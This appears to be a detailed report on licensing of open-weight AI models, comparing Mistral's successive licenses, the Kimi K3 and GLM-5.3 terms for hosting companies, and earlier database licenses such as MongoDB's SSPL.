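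The absence of a price war is evidence against assuming that a permissive license automatically brings many hosts who undercut the developer. The freedom to host may still have helped keep Mistral's own price down, because it made a cheaper rival possible. Limited demand was probably one reason there was no price war. Large 3 was good for an open-weight model when it came out, but not clearly the best. heise online's *Mistral 3* reported a score of 1,418 on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, against 1,423 for the new DeepSeek V3.2. Large 3 also wasn't a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering, and NVIDIA warned that such models could beat it on strict reasoning tasks. Hosts with limited GPUs will usually give them to the models that customers ask for most.

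#### Agreements that the license didn't require

Identical prices could also result from agreements, since a cloud company that shares revenue with Mistral has less room to undercut it. But a company with no agreement might copy Mistral's price list, so identical prices alone don't show that an agreement exists.

Other signs suggest that some launch platforms worked with Mistral in advance. AWS's *Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3 family now available first* (2025) announced the models on Amazon Bedrock the day they were released, and Microsoft announced Large 3 on Azure the same day. Apache 2.0 gives nobody a right to the weights before the developer publishes them, so a platform that has a model of this size ready on the first day has very likely had early access. NVIDIA described its role as a partnership, and Mistral thanked NVIDIA's engineers for making Large 3 run efficiently on their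 hardware.

None of this shows what the companies agreed to, or whether Amazon or Microsoft pays Mistral for Large 3. They may have paid for early access, technical help or the right to use Mistral's brand, which the license doesn't include. But unlike with Large 4, a cloud company that couldn't agree on terms with Mistral for Large 3 could wait until the release, download the model and sell access anyway.

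### Mistral's other Apache releases

Mistral AI has released models under Apache 2.0 since Mistral 7B in 2023. Its list of these releases also includes the two Mixtral models, Mistral Nemo, the image-reading Pixtral 12B, and several small models for coding and reasoning. The Ministral 3 models came out on the same day as Large 3, and Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, followed in March 2026, also under Apache 2.0 according to RGB's *What Mistral AI builds*. Large 3 has nearly five times as many parameters as Mixtral 8x22B, the largest earlier model on the list. Mistral had released the weights of its previous Large models only under a restricted research license.

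## Mistral's restricted releases, 2024 to 2026

Mistral had been restricting some of its open-weight models for more than two years before it released Large 4. It did this with three kinds of license, and kept releasing other models under Apache 2.0 throughout.

Three example users help compare the licenses: a small host with $5 million in annual revenue that wants to sell access to the model, a large bank that wants a coding assistant for its own staff, and a university that wants the model for research. Neither the bank nor the university sells access to models or has an affiliate that does.

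### The Non-Production License

Mistral introduced the Non-Production License on May 29, 2024, together with Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model for writing code. Mistral AI (2024) wrote that its community and partners were building "high-margin products" with its models. The company said this was good news for end users but "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". The new license was meant to ensure that anyone who built a business on Mistral's work did so on terms that were also fair to Mistral. Mistral planned to release one family of products under Apache 2.0 and another under the new license.

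The license allows testing, research, personal use and evaluation of the model, but only in "Non-Production Environments". Programmers call an environment "production" when its software does real work for users. A company could therefore try Codestral on a test server but couldn't give it to its programmers as an everyday tool.

The same clause forbids supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, and names hosted and managed services as examples. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the clause the day after the release, and called the license "extremely restrictive" in *Codestral* (Willison, 2024).

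Anyone who wanted to do more had to ask Mistral for another license, which it could grant or refuse "in Mistral AI's sole discretion". In *License*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, mrfakename asked whether Mistral planned to switch to Apache 2.0. Someone replied, quoting both clauses and advising people to stay away from these models.

Laurent points out that Codestral's license doesn't count outputs as derivatives, so the limits on derivatives don't apply to the code the model writes. If a bank's programmer got a useful function out of Codestral during a trial, the bank could apparently keep it. But the programmer couldn't use Codestral every day to write the bank's software, because that would no longer be a test.

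The small host couldn't offer Codestral without Mistral's permission, even for free. The bank could evaluate it but needed a license before using it in production. The university could use it for research, although a permanent coding assistant for all its students would be hard to describe as non-production use.

### The Research License

In July 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, under a stricter license called the Research License. It later used the same license for Pixtral Large, which also accepts images as input, and for Ministral 8B.

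Mistral put a restrictive license even on Ministral 8B, a model small enough for individuals to run. According to Mistral AI, it needs 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, which the best consumer graphics cards have. Yet Mixtral 8x22B, which needs 300 gigabytes, was free for everyone under Apache 2.0.

Mistral AI's license for these models allows use only for "Research Purposes", meaning personal, scientific or academic research that is non-commercial and has no direct or indirect connection to a business. Employees may not use the model in their daily tasks, and a company may not run even a test or proof of concept if the activity is intended to generate revenue. The bank therefore lost the free trial it had with Codestral. The license also prohibits any distribution by a commercial entity, paid or free, and again gives hosted services as an example.

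#### Outputs and derivatives

The Research License treats outputs in the opposite way to the Non-Production License. Mistral claims no ownership of them, but users may use them only for research. If a doctoral student generated part of a program with Mistral Large 2 and founded a company two years later, the company couldn't sell the program with that part in it. The rule is hard to enforce because code and text usually carry no trace of the model that generated them, but a careful company would still have wanted to know where the code came from.

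The same limit applies to derivatives, whoever makes them. A researcher who fine-tunes the model may share the result and add their own terms, provided they state prominently that they modified it, but recipients may still use it only for research.

#### A full contract

Mistral wrote the Research License as a complete agreement that includes most of the terms the MIT text lacks. It applies "regardless of the source" of the copy, and anyone who uses the model thereby accepts it. Mistral probably wanted the license to be enforceable as a contract even if copyright didn't cover the weights.

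French law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the courts of Paris. If a user breaks the terms, Mistral can end the license, and the user must then delete every copy. A user who sues anyone for infringement over the model loses the entire license, whereas under Apache 2.0 they would lose only the patent license.

Companies that wanted a commercial license had to apply through a contact form on Mistral's website. Mistral's documentation didn't list a price, and the license again left approval entirely to Mistral.

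Without such an agreement, the small host and the bank couldn't use these models. The university could use them for its own research, but it was doubtful whether it could use them for research that a company paid for, because the definition excludes projects with even an indirect connection to commercial activity.

### Devstral 2 and the revenue cap

Mistral released another coding model, the 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2, on December 9, 2025, a week after it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. This time it did not limit what people could use the model for.

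Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) repeats the MIT grant almost word for word and then adds a condition. Nobody may "exercise any rights under this license" if their company's global consolidated revenue was more than $20 million in the preceding month (about $240 million a year). A company above the cap can ask Mistral's sales department for a commercial license, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model through Mistral's own services.

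The words "any rights" make the condition stricter than it may look. VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that a company above the cap can't use the model even internally. The bank couldn't load it onto a test server, although it could load Codestral. Fine-tuning the model doesn't avoid the cap, which also applies to derivatives, including those made by someone else.

Below the cap, a company could do almost anything with the model, including compete with Mistral. Mistral planned to charge $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens for Devstral 2 after a free introductory period. The model runs on four H100 GPUs, so a host below the cap could have run it on half of an ordinary data-center server and charged less than Mistral, without owing Mistral anything.

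#### Who is above the cap

The condition is based on the revenue of "your company (or that of your employer)". Read literally, it bars a bank's programmer from trying Devstral 2 at home on a weekend, because the bank's revenue is too high.

The license also causes trouble for universities because it has no exception for research or nonprofits. Many research universities take in far more than $240 million a year from tuition, grants and other sources. Such a university could argue that it isn't a "company" and that grants aren't revenue, but it is certainly an employer. A researcher there who had used Mistral Large 2 freely may have had no right to use Devstral 2.

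Because the cap applies only to the preceding month's revenue, a company can lose its rights under the license and later regain them. A toymaker with $150 million in annual sales sells well under $20 million in most months. If it sells $30 million in December, it loses the right to use the model in January and regains it in February if January's sales were ordinary.

The word "consolidated" takes in a company and the subsidiaries it controls, but not its parent. A small startup that belongs to a very large group might therefore be under the cap, unless a court read "global" to mean the whole group. The Large 4 license closes this gap for hosts by mentioning affiliates.

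The clause is also unclear about customers. If the bank bought access to Devstral 2 from a small host, it would hold no copy of the weights, so it could probably use the model legally despite being above the cap. Mistral probably didn't intend this, since the only two alternatives the license offers large companies both involve paying Mistral.

Large hosts needed an agreement with Mistral. On launch day, Mistral named NVIDIA's website as a place to try Devstral 2. NVIDIA's revenue is far above $20 million a month, so the two companies had presumably agreed on separate terms.

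#### "Open-source and permissively licensed"

Mistral released a smaller model, Devstral Small 2, on the same day under plain Apache 2.0. *Introducing* (2025), Mistral AI's launch announcement, described both models as "open-source and permissively licensed".

People quickly objected to this. VentureBeat quoted X user xlr8harder, who found the name "modified MIT" "misleading at best" and considered the license proprietary. Willison called it "janky" the same day. *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026) also includes the license in a collection about licenses that some developers call open source but that don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

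The critics were right that Devstral 2's license is not permissive. It gives a bank none of the rights it gives a hobbyist, whereas a permissive license would give both the same rights. In Mistral's defense, the license differs little from the real MIT license for independent programmers and small companies, who are a large part of the audience for open models. Mistral had chosen its words more carefully in 2024, when it described Codestral only as "open-weight", as ITPro's *Mistral AI just launched Codestral* noted.

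The restriction did limited practical harm to large companies. Devstral Small 2 runs on a single GPU and solved 68.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, compared with 72.2% for Devstral 2. VentureBeat suggested Devstral Small 2 as a substitute for companies above the cap, but warned that the gap between the two models might be larger in real work than on the test.

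### Mistral Medium 3.5

Mistral dates its next restricted model, Mistral Medium 3.5, to April 28, 2026. It has 128 billion parameters and replaced Devstral 2 in Mistral's coding agent. Unlike Devstral 2, it was also a general flagship model, which Mistral used in its chat assistant. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* described its license as a break from Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0.

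Mistral called this license "modified MIT" too, and two websites interpreted the name in opposite ways. AI Productivity's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Launches with Open Weights but No Commercial Use* said that even a freelancer couldn't use the model for work. Local AI Master's *Mistral Medium 3.5* said that commercial use was unlimited and that the modification only stopped people from training large competing models.

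Both accounts conflict with the model card, the page where a developer describes a model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* allows commercial and non-commercial use "with exceptions for companies with large revenue", which contradicts the first website. The card also does not mention a ban on training rival models.

The card doesn't include the revenue cap, but it is probably $20 million a month again. The license file listed in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* is 1.7 kilobytes, about the same size as the Devstral 2 license, while the plain MIT text is only about 1.1 kilobytes. Mistral most likely reused the Devstral 2 text with few or no changes. A company with revenue near the cap should still check the license file.

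If the text is the same, the small host may also sell access to Medium 3.5, the bank again may not use the weights at all, and the university's position again depends on its revenue.

#### Few hosts used the permission

Medium 3.5 looked like a good opportunity for a small host. Mistral charged $1.50 per million input tokens, more than twice what it now charges for Large 4, and $7.50 per million output tokens, more than three times the Large 4 price. It also said that four GPUs were enough to run the model.

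Even so, Medium 3.5's page on Hugging Face showed 90,921 downloads in a month but listed no hosts from Hugging Face's network. Small hosts outside that network may have sold access to it. Cost was probably one obstacle, because Medium 3.5 isn't divided into experts and uses all 128 billion parameters for every token, about three times as many as Mistral Large 3 uses. The cap also kept out the cloud companies that had offered Large 3, unless they signed an agreement.

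#### What Mistral called it

Some users disliked the license, and one discussion on the Hugging Face page for *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* is titled "This modified MIT stinks." ConductAtlas recorded that Mistral changed the model's label in its documentation from "Open" to the more precise "Modified MIT". In the model card, Mistral nevertheless called the license an "open-source license" and included the exception for large companies in the same sentence.

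Medium 3.5 was the flagship only briefly. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) lists the model as deprecated from October 31, 2026, two days after Mistral released the Large 4 weights, and lists Large 4 as its replacement.

### From purpose to size to line of business

The table shows what each of the three users may do without a separate license from Mistral. The row for Medium 3.5 assumes that Mistral kept the $20 million cap.

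| Model | What the license looks at | Small host | Large bank | University |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codestral (May 2024) | Purpose | Nothing commercial | Testing and evaluation | Research and testing |
| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | Purpose | Nothing commercial | Nothing for its business | Non-commercial research |
| Devstral 2 (December 2025) | Company size | Any use, including hosting | Nothing | Any use if under the cap |
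| Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Company size | Any use, including hosting | Nothing | Any use if under the cap |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Line of business | Nothing commercial | Any use in its business | Any use in its research |

Mistral's 2024 licenses restricted use according to its purpose. For Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5, Mistral based the restrictions on a company's revenue instead. The Large 4 restrictions depend on what business the company is in, so a bank's revenue and the purpose of its project don't matter.

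Under a purpose limit, a company has to monitor every project, because a permitted experiment can turn into a product. Under a revenue cap, it only has to check its accounts, but it must do so every month. If the rule depends on its line of business, the company can usually check once, then again when it launches a new service or changes owners.

Mistral had already barred hosting in 2024, but as one example in a ban on nearly all commercial use, which restricted hosts no more than banks or software companies. The Large 4 license keeps only the part of that ban about hosts.

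When Mistral introduced Codestral, it complained that other companies built high-margin products on its models without contributing anything. It has since moved away from that complaint. A software company can now build Large 4 into its product's features and pay Mistral nothing, whatever margin it earns.

Mistral has kept the older approach for some models. When RGB reviewed Mistral's model list in August 2026, Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model, was still under a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use. By then, Mistral no longer published the weights of its current Codestral model.

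### Who gained and who lost with Large 4

Nobody gained from the new license compared with Mistral Large 3, whose Apache 2.0 license already allowed everyone every use. Some users did gain compared with Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5, most clearly the large bank, which had no right to run either model on its own machines and can now run a much larger one there for free. The same is true of a high-revenue insurer, carmaker or government supplier, provided no company in its group runs a MaaS business. A university with a large budget no longer has to wonder whether it counts as a company. The bank's programmer can also try the model at home.

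The Large 4 license also gives growing companies some security. A software company that built its product on Devstral 2 would have lost its rights to use the model in the month after its revenue passed $20 million. If it builds on Large 4, it keeps those rights however large it grows.

Small hosting companies have lost the most. They could sell access to Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 without Mistral's permission, but they need it for Large 4 even if they have only one paying customer. The same is true of startups that sell a fine-tuned model through an API. A startup with an open-ended chat product didn't need permission for the earlier models as long as it was small. Under the Large 4 license, it has to work out whether its users have "meaningful control over the inputs".

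Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have needed an agreement with Mistral for both Devstral 2 and Large 4. Their revenue was above the cap in the Devstral 2 license, and their hosting businesses bring them under the condition for Large 4.

The small host's loss is partly theoretical. Large 4 needs far more hardware than the four H100s that can run Devstral 2, and few companies with $5 million in revenue would rent that much for a single model.

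The high cost may also help explain why Mistral dropped the revenue cap. Most companies that can afford to run a trillion-parameter model are large, so a cap of $20 million a month would have excluded most of them. Mistral gave up the license fees it could have charged large companies for running the model themselves, but it kept control over who may sell the model in competition with its API, and that control was probably worth more.

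A small host that already serves Medium 3.5 can keep serving it, because deprecating the model doesn't cancel the license on downloaded copies. But the host will have to ask Mistral for permission before serving the successor that Mistral now recommends.

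## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: two other licenses with terms for hosts

Two Chinese developers singled out hosts in their licenses earlier in 2026 than Mistral did. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, and Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 in late August. Both licenses are close to the MIT text for most users but add terms for companies that run a Model as a Service (MaaS) business. Unlike Mistral, both developers let hosts sell access without asking if their revenue is below a threshold, which is $20 million a year for Moonshot and $10 billion for Z.ai.

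### The Kimi K3 license

Moonshot released its previous generation of models under a lightly modified MIT license. The July 2025 license for Kimi K2 added only a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". A host of any size could sell access to the model. As Willison noted on the day of the K3 release, the new license keeps the display rule, adds the condition for hosts and is no longer labeled "modified MIT".

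Moonshot AI defines Model as a Service as giving a third party "access to language model inference or fine-tuning", for example through an API, in a way that lets the third party "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Inference means running a model to get answers from it. The definition excludes products that use the model only inside "specific features or harnesses", and services that only pass requests to a model that another company runs.

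If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and their combined revenue passes $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using the model for any commercial purpose. The license sets no price for this agreement and doesn't require Moonshot to sign one.

All of the group's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. The threshold is also much lower than the $20 million a month set for Mistral's Devstral 2. Because the license refers to "any" 12 months, a company that once passed the threshold arguably remains subject to the condition even if its sales later fall.

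Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The model's size makes the exemption for small hosts even less useful. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, too much for a server with eight H200 GPUs. A host with $5 million in revenue may sell access to K3 without asking, but it would have to spend a good part of that revenue on hardware. The exemption is probably more useful to a startup that rents machines to sell its own fine-tuned version to a few customers.

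#### How close the wording is to Mistral's

The phrase "meaningful control over the inputs", which Cornelißen quoted from the Large 4 license, appeared in Moonshot's license three months earlier. Both definitions also mention parameters and training data and make the same two exclusions, and both conditions cover affiliates and any commercial use. That much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Mistral didn't necessarily copy Moonshot, since both companies could have worked from the same older text.

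Moonshot's wording is clearer than the published accounts of Mistral's on two points. It refers to "language model inference" generally, so a company that hosts only other developers' models still runs a MaaS business. It also expressly exempts internal use, even by hosts. If Mistral's license contains a similar exemption, the stricter reading of its condition would be wrong. The similarity between the two texts makes such an exemption more plausible but doesn't prove that Mistral included one.

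Moonshot counts a use as internal only if it doesn't make the model, its outputs or its "underlying capabilities" available to third parties. A large cloud company could therefore use K3 to sort its invoices without an agreement, but it would need one to use K3 to write replies for its support desk, because customers would receive the model's output.

The word "harnesses" in Moonshot's license helps companies that sell coding agents. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and files to work on. A coding agent has a good claim to the exclusion if customers can reach the model only through the harness, even though they can type whatever they like. Cornelißen's account of the Mistral license mentions only specific features, not harnesses.

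#### The display rule and certified partners

The display rule applies to products regardless of who makes them. A shopping app with 150 million monthly users that runs K3 on its own servers must show "Kimi K3" on its interface, even if the model only answers questions about deliveries. The Large 4 license has no such rule, so it is less demanding for a very large consumer product.

Both the display rule and the condition for hosts are waived when someone uses the model through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". The shopping app could drop the label by buying access from a certified host. Besides complying with the license, hosts therefore have another reason to become partners, because they can free their largest customers from a display rule that would apply if those customers ran the weights themselves.

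### How hosts came to offer Kimi K3

Moonshot needed other companies to host K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced the model in mid-July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Banning other companies from hosting K3 would have left customers waiting. A plain MIT license would have let those companies serve them, but Moonshot would have had no claim on the revenue.

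On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter, most of which charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that by July 30, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 as a managed service from Fireworks, another host, on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

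At least some of these hosts had probably reached an agreement with Moonshot before the release, since most such companies are above the threshold and a model this large takes time to set up. The matching prices are also consistent with this, although hosts matched Mistral's prices for Large 3 too, which required no agreement.

#### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

The largest cloud companies took longer. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters on August 26 that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds (*China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, 2026). The talks were at an early stage. Moonshot didn't respond to Reuters, and the three cloud companies declined to comment.

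Besides the percentage, the two sides still had to settle data access and how to audit token use. A developer can't see how many tokens another company's servers generate, so if Moonshot's share depends on use, Moonshot has to trust the host's count or get some way to check it.

Politics made the talks harder. US officials had accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's model Fable to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Moonshot denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Its license requires an American cloud company to sign a contract with a developer that the US government may sanction, whereas the cloud company could download an MIT-licensed model without dealing with the developer at all.

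Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, according to Reuters' sources. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement in July without giving the percentage.

#### Amazon's agreement

Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its platform for hosted models, in September. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported on September 21 that this put the rumored revenue sharing into effect, with payments based on how much customers use the model. Moonshot had reached a similar arrangement with Alibaba Cloud and was still negotiating with other foreign cloud companies.

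TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* went further and described the arrangement as covering the world's three largest cloud companies, but Amazon was the only one of the three it named as offering K3. The two news items share most of their wording, so they probably come from the same source and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Neither gives a percentage, so it is unclear whether Amazon accepted anything close to 30%.

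Bedrock already offered the older Kimi K2.5 by July 10, according to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026). Moonshot had released K2.5 under the license that only required large products to display its name, so Amazon could host it without sharing revenue. Amazon's customers waited about eight weeks for K3 after its weights came out. The license may not explain the whole delay, but Moonshot did gain Amazon as a paying partner.

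#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) described it as available for independent deployment, which would be true under either the K3 terms or looser ones.

Moonshot probably kept the condition for hosts. When it moved from K2 to K2.5, it reused the display clause and changed only the model's name. It also probably had little reason to drop a condition that had brought in Amazon six weeks earlier. But this is an inference, so a host with an agreement for K3 should check the new license file and whether its agreement covers later models.

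### The GLM-5.3 license

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its earlier models under the plain MIT license. For GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, it wrote its own license in English and Chinese. According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT company noze, the license contains the MIT text almost word for word, an explicit right to run and fine-tune the model, and one added condition.

Z.ai's condition for GLM-5.3 resembles Moonshot's for Kimi K3 even more closely than Mistral's does. Its main sentence, which Brand and Lambert (2026) quote in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, matches the one in the K3 license except for the revenue threshold and the host's obligation. According to noze, the two licenses also share the same definition of Model as a Service (MaaS), with the same two exclusions. A company whose group includes a MaaS business and has combined revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive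 months must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use of the model.

At that level, the condition affects Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few other very large companies. Nearly all specialized hosts are far below it, and for them the license works like the MIT license.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts that need approval | Group revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Group revenue above $10 billion in 12 months | All |
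| What the host must do | Sign an agreement with Moonshot | Pass Z.ai's security review | Get a license from Mistral |
| Very large products | Must display "Kimi K3" | No extra duty | No extra duty |
| A host's internal use | Free | No exemption reported | Unclear |
| Host with $5 million in revenue | Free | Free | Needs a license |
| Host with $200 million in revenue | Needs an agreement | Free | Needs a license |
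| Cloud company with $100 billion in revenue | Needs an agreement | Needs a review | Needs a license |

#### What the security review involves

The license doesn't list any tests, documents or deadlines. It leaves the scope and method of the review to Z.ai, which must determine them "reasonably".

noze's summary omits that word, but it could matter a great deal to a cloud company. If Z.ai asked to see how a host detects customers who use the model for hacking, the request would be easy to defend as part of a reasonable security review. A demand for 30% of revenue wouldn't be. Moonshot and Mistral can ask for money as the price of permission, while Z.ai's text gives it no obvious right to do so. Z.ai could still take its time, though, and a cloud company that thought the review unreasonable would have to argue the point with the developer or in court.

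#### Why Z.ai might want one

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and promised to release the weights within two weeks. It held them back at first because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. noze dates their release to August 25, three days before the deadline.

In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from further training, during which "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2 and 36 for Kimi K3. Z.ai also tried the model on real software with Chinese security teams. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, the oldest of which dated from 1981, according to figures cited in SemiAnalysis'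 *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

These abilities are the most likely reason for the review, although that connection appears in neither the clause nor the model card. The review would be an odd way to prevent attacks, because it applies to the companies that already have the largest security departments. A small host that doesn't check its customers can sell the same model without any review, and an attacker can download the weights. The best argument for the threshold is that a giant cloud could offer the model to far more people than anyone else could. Z.ai may also have wanted to make the largest clouds talk to it before selling its model, as Moonshot's license already required, though nothing in Z.ai's own license entitles it to payment.

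### Is ASML an affiliate of Mistral?

All three licenses extend to affiliates, but who counts as an affiliate matters most under the GLM-5.3 license. Most hosts pass the Kimi K3 license's $20 million revenue threshold on their own, so it rarely matters whose revenue they have to add. Hardly any host passes the GLM-5.3 license's $10 billion threshold on its own, so whether a medium-sized host needs Z.ai's review can depend entirely on whether a rich shareholder counts as its affiliate.

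Mistral, for example, lists GLM-5.3 in its model catalog. Its revenue is far below $10 billion, but ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought about 11% of Mistral in September 2025 and has sales of more than $30 billion a year. If ASML counts as Mistral's affiliate, Mistral needs to pass the review before it can sell access to GLM-5.3. Otherwise, it can sell access without the review, unless some other company counts as its affiliate.

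Brand and Lambert point out that the English text of the license doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses 关联方, which Chinese law defines. If affiliation requires control, Mistral is free to host the model, because a shareholder with 11% normally doesn't control a company.

The Chinese term can cover more companies, because China's accounting standards count two companies as related parties if one has significant influence over the other, even without control. A shareholder with less than the usual 20% of the votes can still have such influence if it takes part in the company's decisions. ASML received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee with its investment. The seat is advisory, so Mistral would have the better argument here too, but it would have to argue about how much ASML influences its decisions and couldn't rely on the size of the stake alone.

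A host that hasn't passed the review or signed a contract with Z.ai would want to know which language version prevails if the two differ. Mistral may have avoided the question by doing one or the other.

The same uncertainty affects Mistral's shareholder ASML. ASML doesn't sell access to any model, but if it and Mistral are affiliates, it belongs to a group that runs a MaaS business and takes in more than $10 billion. It would then apparently need Z.ai's review before its engineers could use GLM-5.3 at work and, by the same logic, a license from Mistral to use Large 4. Mistral is unlikely to refuse a shareholder a license, but a company with a stake in a host less friendly to Mistral couldn't count on getting one.

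A drafter could prevent all of this by adding one sentence that defines affiliates by a percentage of the votes. Apache 2.0 has included such a definition since 2004, but Moonshot's license and the English text of Z.ai's license don't have one.

### Large models without terms for hosts

Hosts can still get strong models under permissive licenses, including one from Z.ai itself. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters, is under the unmodified MIT license. By September 2, people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 times for GLM-5.3, according to noze. The license can't explain much of that gap, because the larger model's terms are just as free for almost everyone. Flash needs less than half the memory, which is enough for most people to prefer it.

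GLM-5.2 also remains available under the MIT license, so a cloud company that didn't want to submit to Z.ai's review could offer it instead. The older model is clearly weaker at long programming tasks. In the model card, it scores 46.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 66.9% for GLM-5.3. But both have the same base model, so a cloud company with enough skill could try to close the gap by training GLM-5.2 further.

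Motif-3, from the South Korean company Motif Technologies, is another model under plain MIT, and Brand and Lambert say it scores well for its size. They also report that Google and Meta have switched from custom licenses to Apache 2.0 for their open models. Meta's restrictions on Llama were among the best known in the field.

The leading Chinese developers, by contrast, have moved toward more restrictive licenses. Many of them adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT. By September 2026, in addition to the terms for K3 and GLM-5.3, MiniMax required agreements for its M3 model above a revenue threshold and prohibited some uses. Alibaba released its largest Qwen model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, under a custom license. Reuters' sources said Alibaba was also seeking revenue-sharing agreements with major users of its new model. Alibaba had agreed to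 make the same kind of payment to Moonshot for K3.

A developer can only ask for such terms if hosts want the model badly enough. Moonshot was in a strong position because customers wanted more access to K3 than it could provide. Mistral's position is weaker. Cornelißen reported that Large 4 scored 26 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, when Mistral released the weights, while GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 32. A host with $200 million in revenue can sell access to GLM-5.3 without asking anyone, so it needs some other reason to negotiate with Mistral. Cost could be one, because an average task from the index cost $2.06 with Large 4 and $5.01 with GLM-5.3, although it cost only $0.60 with DeepSeek's model.

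## Database companies that restricted cloud hosts

Software companies had trouble with cloud hosts years before AI developers did. Many popular databases came from companies that gave away the source code and earned money from extra features, support or their own hosted version. Cloud companies could use the same code to sell a hosted version to their existing customers.

MongoDB, Elastic and Redis are the closest precedents for Mistral's hosting condition. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) describes how investors pressed such companies for better returns, and how some responded with more restrictive licenses. In several cases this led to a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of the existing code.

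### MongoDB, 2018

Until October 2018, MongoDB released its database under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). Anyone could host the database commercially, but a company that let others use a modified version over a network had to publish that version's source code. A cloud company could still keep its own backup, billing and monitoring software secret.

On October 16, 2018, MongoDB adopted the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which it had written, for all later releases, including fixes to old versions (MongoDB, 2018). The company had spent about $300 million on research and development over ten years and complained that cloud vendors captured the value of such work while contributing little.

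MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* quotes the license's operative clause, section 13. A company that offers the program to third parties as a service must publish the source code of everything it uses to run that service, including its management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software. The code must be complete enough for a user to run the same service, and it must be released under the same license.

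The SSPL doesn't strictly ban hosting, but the burden is so heavy that hosts are likely to ask for a commercial license instead, according to Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024), a law firm's analysis. A large cloud company may use the same monitoring and storage software for hundreds of products, and it won't publish all of that software to sell one database. In theory, a host can still comply with the SSPL without MongoDB's consent, but it can't comply with Mistral's condition on its own.

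MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open source licenses, and withdrew it when rejection looked certain. In January 2021 the organization's board published a statement, *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, which called such licenses "fauxpen" because companies that use them claim to be open while taking rights away. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell attacked the statement the next day in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (2021), but MongoDB acknowledges that the organization doesn't consider its software open source.

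Fast Wonder Blog's *Freeriding and Rebellion* notes that nobody forked MongoDB after the change. One likely reason is that the last version under the old terms wasn't permissively licensed, so a cloud company that forked it would have had to publish its own improvements. In January 2019, Amazon instead launched DocumentDB, its own database, which could run many programs written for MongoDB.

#### Did the license bring in money?

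MongoDB has done well since. Its revenue rose 24% to $781.7 million in the quarter that ended on October 31, 2026, and revenue from Atlas, its hosted service, rose 29%, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026).

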